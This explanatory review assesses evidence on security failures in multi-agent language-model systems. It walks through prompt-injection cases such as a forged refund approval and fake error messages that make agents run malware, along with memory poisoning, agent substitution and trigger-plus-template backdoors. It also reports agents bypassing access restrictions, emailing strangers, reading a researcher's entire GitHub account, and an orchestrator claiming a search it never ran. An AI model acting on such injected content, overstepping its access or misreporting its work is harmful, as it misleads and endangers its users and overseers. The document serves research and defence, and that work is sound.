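# Case studies of deployed multi-agent language-model systems as evidence about security failures

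## What counts as real-world evidence about a multi-agent system

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which several programs, each running on a large language model, pass work to one another. Companies use such systems to process documents, answer customers and write code. Two widely used coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can start helper agents when a job is large. Security matters because these programs change files, send messages and spend money. Much of the published work on how they fail comes from laboratories, and the results may not carry over to systems in real use.

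### A stranger's message and a refund

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result, and repeats. A script that calls a language model at fixed points, without this loop, is a workflow and does not count as an agent.

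An invented online shop uses three agents. The front-desk agent reads messages from anyone and can look up parcels. The accounts agent never deals with the public, but it can edit customer records and pay refunds. An orchestrator splits each case into parts and assigns them to the other two. All three write to a common case file, their shared memory. When the orchestrator asks the accounts agent to pay someone, it delegates a task that needs powers the orchestrator does not have.

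A stranger writes to a company about a late parcel and adds a line, styled as an internal note, saying that a manager has approved a £400 payment to the card listed below. The front-desk agent includes the approval in its summary of the case, and the orchestrator turns the summary into a refund task. The accounts agent receives only this internal request, not the stranger's message, and makes the payment.

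Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. It works because language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf.

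The note crossed two trust boundaries, which are points where data, instructions or authority pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. Most designers would expect trouble at the boundary between the stranger and the shop, but it is easier to forget a check between the front desk and accounts. If the false approval stays in the case file, another agent may act on it later.

### What the definition leaves out

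*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, defines a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, whether through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The number of models doesn't matter, so two agents that run on the same model still count as two. An agent that asks its model the same question ten times and takes the majority answer is still one agent, and so is an agent that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A planner, a critic and a verifier do not make a system multi-agent if all three are steps within a single participant.

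Who owns the agents also affects what evidence an investigator can get. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed entirely by one organisation, shared environments where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. The invented shop holds all the logs for its case. If the agents belonged to different firms, an investigator might need records from all of them to find out where an instruction came from.

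### Did the interaction matter?

A failure in a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with the system having several agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction between agents can play in a failure.

An *inherited* failure would also have happened with a single agent. If a lone agent with refund powers would also have paid out on the stranger's note, splitting the shop's work between agents did not contribute to the failure. Interaction *amplifies* a failure that was already possible when it makes the failure more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging. A *composition-induced* failure appears only when the parts are combined. A *structurally multi-agent* failure concerns a property that exists only between agents, such as the independence of two bidders who should not collude, or the integrity of a vote.

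Researchers can test for inherited, amplified and composition-induced failures by removing the link between the agents, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or vanishes. The version without the link is a matched control, meaning a copy of the test that lacks only the suspected cause. This test does not work for collusion, because two bidders with no connection have nothing to collude through, so the comparison has to keep the relation between the agents in place. Most of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack a comparison suited to the effect in question.

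In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same 100 harmful browser tasks to single-agent and multi-agent systems, which provides a matched control for amplification. The user was the attacker, and the systems ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A single agent completed 10% of the tasks. An orchestrator completed 31% with four specialists, one each for navigating, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking. Hagag and colleagues think the specialists complied because each saw only a fragment of the job. When four specialists worked as equals and could all see the goal, they completed 7%. The difference between 7% and 10% could easily be chance, but the difference between 7% and 31% is harder to attribute to chance, so the arrangement matters and adding agents need not increase compliance with harmful requests. With the newer GPT-5.4,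 completion stayed at 3% or below however the roles were divided.

Composition is easiest to see with private data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a scenario in which one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has records of what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. Each gives a truthful and harmless answer. No single agent has enough information to reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one, but someone who questions all three learns this.

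Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, more formally tested a composed attack that combines a trigger phrase in the user's request with a doctored prompt template inside one remote agent. They ran the system with neither half, with each half alone, and with both. Once optimised, the attack activated far more often with both halves than with either alone. In some of the optimised set-ups, though, the template alone activated the attack in 40 or 50% of runs, which looks more like the trigger amplifying the template's effect than like an attack that needs both halves.

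The label a result gets sometimes depends on the choice of control. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave Claude Code 180 questions about fictional facts, with the evidence in a store of files. They left the genuine records in place and added forged ones that contradicted them. The orchestrator ran on Anthropic's Opus 5, and in the main condition the sub-agent ran on the weaker Haiku 4.5. The results below are for five forged documents in a store of 35 files.

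| Who read the files | Answers that followed the forgery, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 orchestrator, alone | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5, alone | 136 |
| Sub-agent on Haiku 4.5, for the orchestrator | 75 |
| Sub-agent on Opus 5, for the orchestrator | 0 |
| Sub-agent, with no forgeries in the store | 0 |

The orchestrator's error rate was under 1% when it worked alone and 42% when it delegated to a sub-agent running Haiku 4.5, which is why Wang and Mannby describe a break that appears only in the multi-agent system. Haiku 4.5 alone had an error rate of 76%, so the 42% can also be read as a weakness inherited from Haiku that the rest of the system partly corrected. Both comparisons are legitimate. The orchestrator alone is the right baseline for measuring how much delegation raises a strong agent's error rate, and Haiku alone is the right baseline for testing whether the weakness requires a second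 agent. Delegation itself does not seem to cause the errors, since the rate was zero when the sub-agent ran on the same model as the orchestrator. The wording of the question was not controlled, however. An orchestrator writes its own brief, so the sub-agent worked from a different question than the orchestrator did when alone, and Wang and Mannby could match the wording only in their own test harness.

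A study's conclusion can also depend on which events it counts. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios involving private data. Final answers leaked private data in 43.2% of single-agent runs and 27.2% of multi-agent runs, so dividing the work appeared to help. The multi-agent figure rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and entries in shared memory were also counted. A single agent sends no messages to other agents, and El Yagoubi and colleagues accept only the final answers as a fair comparison.

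### From simulation to ordinary use

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to test first in simulations, then in isolated sandboxes, then in small pilots under extra supervision, and finally in full deployment with monitoring. Security evidence follows a similar progression, with one additional stage in the middle.

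In a simulation, the agents may be real models, but their surroundings exist only as text or simple code. A testbed is a system that researchers build or configure themselves, usually with working tools and files, to run controlled experiments. In a replica of a shipped system, researchers run the same product that customers get, but in surroundings the researchers have made. The Claude Code experiment is an example of a replica. Wang and Mannby ran the real software with fictional facts and took away the orchestrator's file tools to force it to delegate. A live trial places agents among real people, accounts or services for a limited time. In ordinary use, nobody has arranged anything for a study, and the data come from logs, complaints and incident reports.

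Field evidence about a deployed system comes from live trials, ordinary use, or events that reached real users, services or organisations. A replica gives good evidence about the product but weak evidence about the conditions in which the product is used.

Evidence from deployed systems is more realistic than evidence from simulations, but it gives researchers less control. An experimenter can cut a link in a simulation and rerun it a thousand times, which is impossible with a past incident. Often nobody knows how many tasks, runs or deployments the failure could have happened in, so a count of failures can't be converted into a rate.

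Short simulations miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another, and simulations with few tools can hide an agent's poor judgement about which tool to use. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which would be larger for less trustworthy simulations. This is a sensible precaution, but the size of the factor is a matter of judgement, so the result is hardly a measurement. Pilots can also mislead, because the extra human supervision may catch problems that would get through later.

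### Attacks, accidents and harm

Some failures involve no attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the lorries. Each step follows reasonably from the one before. El Yagoubi and colleagues also include a level of testing with no adversary, to catch leaks caused by default settings or over-helpful models. The distinction between accidents and attacks matters for any forecast because accidents should grow roughly with use, while attacks also depend on who finds the system worth attacking.

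A demonstrated attack is one that researchers showed to be possible on a shipped system, with no real victim. Realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, such as the shop's missing £400. Some less serious problems fall between the two. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish data exposed inside a system from data that crosses a trust boundary without authorisation, and distinguish both from actual exploitation. They measure leakage only as a proxy for potential harm.

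Demonstrations also tend to come from a search for attacks that work. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of staged prompt injection against two commercial agents, assembled 479 pairs of normal and attacked runs, and kept an attack only if it had succeeded. The paper states that such a collection shows the attacks are feasible but does not measure how often they succeed. Yang and colleagues similarly note that a flaw found in a controlled environment may or may not be common in deployed systems. Catalogues of incidents come closer to measuring how common a flaw is, though they include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

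### Why 70% in a laboratory is not 70% in the field

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt-injection attacks as chains of stages, and traces their development from simple two-stage exploits in 2023 to five-stage attacks. Treating an attack as a chain suggests estimating its chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. Arif and colleagues already do this for their attack, multiplying the chance that the trigger reaches the compromised agent by the chance that the template works once it gets there.

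The following formula extends that idea to an injected attack on a system like the shop. It is an accounting aid devised for this report, and nobody has fitted it to data.

*Chance of harm per task = chance of exposure × chance the agent obeys × chance the effect crosses to another agent × chance it reaches enough authority*

Every factor after exposure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose, with values invented purely for illustration, that 1% of tasks contain an injection, that the front-desk agent obeys 30% of those, that 70% of the resulting effects cross to another agent, and that 20% of those reach an agent with enough authority to do damage:

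0.01 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.00042

Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 tasks contain an injection. The agent obeys the injection in 300 of them, the effect crosses to another agent in 210, and 42 end in harm. A laboratory that studied only the crossing could accurately report a success rate of 70%, but the rate of harm per task is 0.042%, about 1,700 times lower.

Researchers have good reasons to test one step of an attack in isolation. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of the agent software OpenClaw, examines attacks that first plant content in an agent's stored files and later trigger a harmful action. For several of these attacks, the researchers loaded the poisoned content in advance, so the planting step succeeded 100% of the time by construction. This gives a clean measurement of the later step, but the measured success rate applies only to agents that someone has already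 compromised.

A low product can still mean many failures at scale. At a million tasks a month, the invented shop would pay 420 fraudulent refunds. Exposure can also rise, since an attacker who finds a working message can send it ten times as often. One false entry in shared memory may reach many later tasks, so harms can arrive in clusters that an average rate would hide.

Borrowing factors from different studies is also risky because multiplying an obedience rate from one model by a crossing rate from another product may give a figure that describes no real system. The aid leaves out most collusion and the misread chart, which involved no injection. For the cases it does cover, exposure is the hardest factor to get from experiments. Researchers who plant the attack themselves have set it to 1, so a realistic value has to come from systems in use.

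## Surveys and interviews: which systems are in use and what their builders report

The people who build and manage deployed agents know things that outsiders can't easily measure, such as what the agents are allowed to do and when a person checks on them. Researchers and security companies have questioned several thousand of these people since 2025. Their answers are fairly good evidence of how companies design these systems, but much weaker evidence of how often the systems fail.

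### Six kinds of system

Deployed multi-agent systems fall into roughly six kinds. Code-repository automation, such as Google's repository agents, sorts bug reports and reviews or writes changes to software. Enterprise assistants, such as ServiceNow's Now Assist, take a request from an employee and delegate it to specialist agents. In a research system, an orchestrator splits a question among sub-agents that search in parallel; Anthropic's engineers described their company's system in a June 2025 post. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw each serve one owner but can interact in the same chat channel or email thread. Open networks, such as the agent social network Moltbook, connect agents with many owners. AI companies also run large numbers of agents internally, such as those OpenAI uses to evaluate its models.

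How closely a system has been studied depends mostly on who can access it. Outside researchers can install a coding tool or an assistant and attack their own copy, and anyone can read a public network. For instance, *aiAuthZ*, a paper on checking agents' authority before they act, describes the Agents of Chaos trial, in which researchers spent two weeks probing assistants that had access to email, chat and files (Kodathala, 2026). Research systems and company fleets are harder to access, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from their owners. A company's engineering post can explain how the parts of a system fit together, but the company chooses which failures to include.

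Pipelines in banks and hospitals are probably the largest gap in the evidence. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked builders what their deployed systems were for, and 44% of the 69 who answered named finance or banking. One team they interviewed automates the paperwork clinicians need for insurance approval. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that fixed order, but decides how to carry out each step. Pan and colleagues anonymised every team, so no outsider can identify this system and test it.

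Academic writing can also lag behind what companies ship. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that such systems are not yet reliable or scalable enough for production, but Claude Code and Codex already start helper agents for paying customers. Newer models may account for some of the gap. Companies can also deploy an unreliable agent if they restrict it enough, as the builders Pan and colleagues questioned mostly did.

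### How builders keep agents in check

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, starting with contacts at large technology companies and then widening to other industries, firm sizes and regions. Fourteen teams had a system in production and six had a pilot with real users. At least three researchers independently coded the notes from each interview.

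They also ran a 47-question online survey, which they promoted at a Berkeley summit on agents and a practitioners' meetup, in an online course, and on social media. Of 306 valid responses, 86 described a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so most of the percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

Among 60 systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Interviewed teams set these limits deliberately, partly because an agent's plans are hard to predict. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely. That team confined the agent to a sandbox and ran automated checks on the results.

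Of 67 systems, 52% mainly served the company's own staff, 40% served outside customers and about 8% served other software. Teams told interviewers that they often deploy internally first because mistakes are less serious there and a colleague can step in. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision makers and also found that early use was concentrated in internal work.

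These samples are small. Even if the 67 systems were a random sample, the 52% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The sample was not random, because many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and I would guess that teams whose agents failed were less likely to reply.

 Pan and colleagues themselves advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

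The main results also do not separate multi-agent systems from single-agent systems. The closest figure, that 59% of 22 systems used more than one model, is weak evidence of how many agents they had.

On security, the interviewed teams said that they currently put the quality and correctness of the output first. They expected restrictions in the design to provide most of the protection:

- One team's agents investigate faults in live services and write bug reports for engineers, but have read-only access and can't change anything.
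- Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the person it is working for.
- Three teams whose agents can make changes run them through checks in a sandbox before they reach production.

When builders ranked five groups of challenges in the survey, 11 of 29 put core technical performance first and only one put governance first.

Such restrictions limit the permissions an attacker can exploit, but they have less effect on how often an agent encounters malicious instructions or whether it follows them. An agent with read-only access can still reveal what it reads to the wrong person, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data.

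In a multi-agent system, the restrictions also have to hold along the whole chain of agents, as the refund in the invented shop example shows. A builder could truthfully describe one agent as read-only even if its output influences another agent that moves money.

Human oversight of agents may have loosened since 2025, but the survey questions differ too much to establish a trend. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for the company Token Security. Its report, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), found that 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents with full autonomy. By October, Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents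 act without human sign-off and 49% could audit every action. Answers about sign-off are hard to compare with answers about how long agents run before a person steps in, because an agent that stops for a person after ten steps may still have taken the first nine without sign-off.

### Where the 88% comes from

Surveys of managers have produced much more alarming numbers. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, announced in February that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an AI agent in the previous twelve months.

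The polling firm Opinion Matters put the question to 750 people in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom. All worked at firms with at least 250 employees, in jobs such as chief technology officer or head of platform management. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) quotes the question as asking whether their organisation had "experienced or suspected" an incident. The 88% figure therefore does not separate unconfirmed suspicions from confirmed incidents.

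In March, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) omitted the qualifier. It gave figures by industry from the same 750 people and stated that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident.

The figure was 52% in Gravitee's November edition, which had 900 respondents, according to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A real drop that large would be surprising, because the share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November. DIGIT's account mentions only incidents that firms "experienced", so a change in the question could explain much of the drop. DIGIT also reports that 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, which is hard to reconcile with only 52% having had an incident in the past year. Perhaps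 the question about revoking access covered a longer period.

Definitions vary just as much between companies. The table lists Gravitee's figures alongside those from AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, and the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys. The alliance ran the earlier survey for the security company Zenity and announced it in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

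| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 | Incident experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Gravitee, November 2026 edition, from DIGIT | 900 | Incident experienced | 52% |
| AvePoint, published June 2026 | 750 | Any of seven kinds of "breach" | 88.4% |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | 107 | Confirmed incident | 18% |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | 107 | Near-miss caught before harm | 36% |
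| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, autumn 2025 | 445 | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, January 2026 | 418 | Incident related to an agent | 65% |

VentureBeat's survey gives the most useful breakdown, though its sample is small and self-selected. Its headline figure is 54% of organisations, but only a third of those had a confirmed incident.

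AvePoint's list of seven kinds of breach includes logging so poor that it hindered an investigation, which is a serious weakness but not a breach in the ordinary sense. Under another item, 49.6% of respondents reported that malicious or untrusted inputs had manipulated their agents. That item also covers unverified outside data and leaks through document retrieval, so the number of deliberate attacks is unknown. AvePoint drew its sample in equal thirds from healthcare, finance and government, which makes the survey one of the few sources on banks and hospitals, but it gives no detail about how their systems work.

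The alliance's two surveys differ by 18 percentage points, although both sampled IT and security professionals and were conducted only months apart. Each had more than 400 respondents, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It probably comes from differences in question wording or recruitment. Each survey's sponsor paid for it, helped write the questionnaire and sells a product for the problem surveyed.

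Two other surveys also produced the figure 88%, but the surveys counted different things, so the match is a coincidence. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports ServiceNow's figure for British firms. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a survey by the login-software company FusionAuth, in which 65% had a confirmed incident related to AI and identity and 23% had a near-miss, for a total of 88%. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study supported by the data-security company Rubrik, found that 98% had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident".

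### What a respondent can know

Self-reports are reasonable evidence about architecture and working habits, since a builder who reports a ten-step limit has usually set that limit or can look it up. They are also the natural way to learn which risks people worry about. They are weaker evidence about incidents, because a manager who reports none may have missed them.

Many respondents have little means of monitoring their agents. In the survey for Zenity, only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. In the survey for Token Security, 68% claimed strong visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. DIGIT reports that only one organisation in eight can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier.

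Missed incidents push a survey figure down and false suspicions push it up. Suppose that a share *p* of firms really had an incident, that an affected firm notices with probability *d*, and that an unaffected firm wrongly suspects one with probability *f*. Then:

*Share answering yes = p × d + (1 − p) × f*

With invented values of 40% for *p*, 50% for *d* and 30% for *f*, 38% of firms answer yes. This is close to the true 40% only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. Half of the affected firms answer no, and almost half of the yes answers come from firms where nothing happened. If better monitoring raises *d* to 80%, the survey figure rises to 50% even though the number of incidents is the same.

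The 88% figure counts firms rather than tasks, so it is not a failure rate even if it is accurate. At the invented shop's rate of 0.042% harm per task, a firm that runs 5,000 tasks a year has an 88% chance of at least one harmful event that year, if the events are independent. A firm that runs 50,000 tasks a year would have the same chance at a tenth of that rate.

None of these incident figures separates failures that needed several agents from failures that a single agent could have produced. In Gravitee's November edition, 97% of respondents did have agents that could communicate with other agents, and 40% had connections to agents at outside organisations, but only 27% had clear accountability across the chain of interactions. VentureBeat found that 74 of 107 organisations had agents that shared credentials, which makes it hard to tell from the logs which agent took an action. Even a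 well-informed manager there might not be able to say whether an incident began with one agent and spread to another.

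## Simulations and small testbeds: what controlled experiments measure

Unlike most managers who answer surveys, researchers who build their own system can find out whether an incident needed several agents, because they plant the attack themselves and keep every log.

### How an attack experiment works

Researchers first fix which agents are in the system, which model each one runs on, what tools they can use and who can message whom. They then choose a set of tasks, such as summarising a web page, and put hostile content at one point, perhaps in a page that one agent will read. They run each task many times with the hostile content and many times without it, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. They use a rule to decide which runs count as successful attacks. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of runs with hostile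 content.

The runs without an attack matter because agents also fail on their own. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an experiment on agents that control robots, a multi-agent set-up completed one task in only 40% of runs without an attack, compared with 70% for a single agent. Counting every unfinished task as a successful attack would have attributed many ordinary failures to the attacker.

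An experiment therefore has the known denominator that case studies usually lack, and another team with the code can repeat it.

Knowing how many trials were run doesn't help much if there were only a few, though. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to extract a secret from a lead agent and its sub-agents. One prompt failed in all five trials. When the attacker repeated the same prompt up to 15 times, it worked in three out of five. Repetition may well make an agent less likely to follow its instructions, but even if it had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. An attack that works 45% of the time would fail in all five trials about one time in twenty.

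### Attacks disguised as error messages

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) reported an influential early experiment in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. A user asks the system to open a file, which contains a fake error message stating that the file is locked and can be read only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passes the message to the orchestrator, which treats it as an ordinary error and directs an agent that can execute code to run the file. The program then gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

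Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three methods of choosing which agent acts next, for five configurations in all. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all now old. They ran each combination of configuration, model, error message and user request ten times. The researchers altered the code-running agent so that it wrote a marker to a file at the point where it would have launched the attack.

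In the main version, a web page sent the agents to download the malicious file. Average success was between 45% and 64%, depending on the configuration. Individual pairings of configuration and model ranged from 2% to 100%. (A simple mean of the published figures for each model gives 49% to 77%, so the models may not all have contributed the same number of runs.)

The baselines are the best part of the design. The same systems read a harmless file or page in 86% to 100% of attempts, so the set-ups worked. Three standard prompt-injection templates succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs where the researchers tried them, and GPT-4o never carried out the attack when the user asked for it directly. Disguising the instruction as an error therefore made a large difference. But no baseline tested a single agent with the same tools on the same fake error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weakness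 depends on having several agents.

Some individual runs are also informative, although they don't establish a rate. In one, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it.

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) later tested agents without an attacker in *Agent Meltdowns*. They gave agents routine tasks and simulated ordinary faults, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a web page that no longer exists. Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as bypassing an access restriction or emailing a stranger. Under the same grading method, 406 runs that finished their task without a fault included one medium-severity action and no high-severity ones.

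This later experiment included Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and specialist agents, and coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code. All the systems took unsafe actions after faults, so the weakness in the 2025 experiment is more likely to be inherited, meaning that a lone agent would share it.

Every run behind the 65% contained a fault, and the coding tools had full access to the computer's files, so the figure is not a rate for everyday work. Jha and colleagues defend the full access by saying that many people run these tools that way. A language model graded the runs. Human experts agreed with 96.5% of its labels for types of behaviour, but a second model that checked 150 of the unsafe runs agreed that something unsafe had happened in only 82% of them.

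One trial run, made while the researchers were still setting up, had effects outside the testbed. A Magentic-One agent looked for a text file on a researcher's website and got a simulated "not found" error. It then found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there, including a safety benchmark that contained requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and university administrators and campus security became involved. This run counts as field evidence because it reached real organisations, whereas the 2,000 runs in the main results are testbed data.

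### "Production traces" from two benchmarks

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) wanted to base their attacks on real failures, so they began with 147 annotated traces, which are logs of the steps an agent takes. They call these "production traces" and conclude that the weaknesses they found arise in "benign deployments". If that were right, the traces would be some of the best public evidence on how multi-agent systems fail in use.

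The traces come from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a dataset made by running agents on two public benchmarks. For GAIA, a set of questions that require searching for information, a manager agent delegated to a search agent. For SWE-Bench, a set of software bugs from GitHub, a single agent did all the work. Deshpande and colleagues limited the length of this agent's output and pushed it to explore, to provoke more errors. The benchmark tasks resemble real work, but no customer or company was relying on the results.

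How often an error appears in these traces therefore depends on which tasks, models and constraints the researchers picked, so a company can't infer from it how often its own system will fail.

Bappy and colleagues screened 836 labelled errors and kept those that an attacker could trigger, that recurred at the same point in several traces, and that corrupted later steps. They sorted the remaining 452 errors, from 108 traces, into four classes of weakness. The examples don't fully support the class names. "Prompt injection via retrieved content" appears in 102 traces, but its example involves no injection. An agent made up a finding and claimed to have found it with its search agent, though the log contains no search.

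Another class, in 77 traces, is "silent agent substitution", in which an impostor takes an agent's place while the system retries a failed step. It affects 26 of the 31 SWE-Bench traces (84%), although that system had only one agent. These traces contain repeated tool calls after an error, with no check that the retry reached the same destination. An attacker might exploit that, but the traces record no substitution.

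All 147 traces also had a perfect security score. Bappy and colleagues take this to confirm that automated evaluation tools can't detect the weaknesses. In the original dataset, however, the score came from human annotators, who judged whether the agent had run unsafe code or used anything that could harm the user. The simplest explanation is that the annotators saw no unsafe actions.

The traces are still a reasonable source of hypotheses. In one, the orchestrator planned four searches but answered at the second step without running any, giving as its reason that it had the answer "from the literature". An attacker might well be able to induce the same shortcut.

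### Ten agents and four attacks

Bappy and colleagues then built a pipeline to test attacks that exploit the four weaknesses. An orchestrator passed each task to a planner. Two researchers, an analyst and a coder worked in parallel, a reviewer and a critic checked their output, and a summariser and a validator prepared the final answer. In each run, all ten agents used the same model, either GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. Without an attack, the pipeline's accuracy was 0.80.

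| Attack | What the researchers planted | What counted as success | Success rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through retrieved content | Overriding instructions, fabricated citations or false completion signals | The content passed at least two handoffs unflagged | 0.61–0.72 |
| Consensus poisoning | Poisoned plans and fake verdicts from the reviewer and critic | The orchestrator committed without verification | 0.79–0.83 |
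| Plan hijacking | False signals that the task was finished | Compliance with the plan fell below 0.5 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Agent substitution | Impostor agents | Later agents accepted and forwarded the content | 0.76–0.78 |

Some of the figures Bappy and colleagues report are inconsistent. They report 20 tasks and three variants of each attack. With four attacks and three models, that makes 720 attacked runs, but they report 1,080. They also report 90 runs without an attack, but 20 tasks on three models would give 60. Thirty tasks would produce both totals, so the 20 is probably the mistake.

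The paper calls injection through retrieved content the most effective attack, although injection has the lowest success rate of the four. "Most effective" may refer to the accuracy of the final answers, which injection reduced most. The paper also gives 0.07 as the largest gap between models for any attack, but its range for injection, 0.61 to 0.72, is a gap of 0.11.

That last slip affects their main conclusion. Bappy and colleagues compare the 0.07 gap between models with a 0.25 gap between attacks, and infer that pipeline structure matters roughly four times as much as model choice. With the corrected figure, the ratio is a little over two.

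The comparison would be unreliable even if the arithmetic were correct. Each attack has its own test for success, so some of the gap between attacks may only reflect differences in how strict the tests are. More importantly, the researchers used the same pipeline throughout, so their experiment cannot show that structure matters. Hagag and colleagues varied both the structure and the model in their browser experiment, and the structure made little difference with the newer model.

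Bappy and colleagues also offer a formal argument. They define a boundary check for each attack, such as a check that a message really comes from the agent it appears to come from. Their formula then amounts to this:

*Chance the attack succeeds = chance that a message between two agents fails the boundary check*

The model affects the chance of success even though the right-hand side contains no term for it. The model writes the messages and generates the responses to them, so one that does not follow hostile instructions would send fewer bad messages. The missing term therefore does not support their conclusion that changing the model would leave the chance of success unchanged.

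The more useful result is that the pipeline seldom got back to a correct answer once an attack had succeeded. The best recovery rate was 0.22, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution, and the rate stayed below 0.10 for every model under injection and plan hijacking. Injected content typically passed through four to six handoffs. Plan hijacking instead ended the task early and prevented later agents from running, so a reviewer near the end of a pipeline offers little protection against it.

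These rates apply to an attacker who has already made substantial progress. Two of the four attacks start with forged verdicts or impostor agents inside the pipeline, so the experiment does not measure how hard it is to get them there.

### What 44 evaluations compared

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, a single agent could have suffered the same kind of failure, but only six included a matched single-agent run. In 36 works, at least one effect had no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of those varied the relation between the agents instead. The two groups overlap, so the counts can't be added. The remaining evaluations show that an attack works on a particular multi-agent system, but not that interaction between the agents caused the failure.

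Success rates from different testbeds are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the 44 works calculated an attack success rate, but what they counted as one success could be a message, an agent or a whole run. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), an experiment on a six-agent system, gives a success rate of 31% for attacks through messages between agents. This is less than half of most of the rates for Bappy and colleagues' pipeline. The six-agent system could be safer, or the experiment could have used weaker attacks or a stricter definition of success.

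In 42 of the 44 works, the same agents took part from start to finish. In the other two, agents could start new agents, within limits and under a single administrator. These testbeds therefore don't show how a stranger's agent gains access to an open network, how much the other agents come to trust it, or whether anyone can fully remove it later.

Shared state, such as a common memory, creates a related problem, because a false entry can outlive the message that caused it. Yang and colleagues want future testbeds to include persistent state. If researchers wipe the memory after every run, they can't see an attack that takes effect a week later.

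Researchers study how attacks spread more than how systems recover from them. Bappy and colleagues counted their pipeline as recovered if it reached a correct answer within the same run. An operator cleaning up after a real attack would also have to find every copy of the false entry, withdraw any permissions that agents had passed on, and check that the system was safe again.

### Attackers who try again

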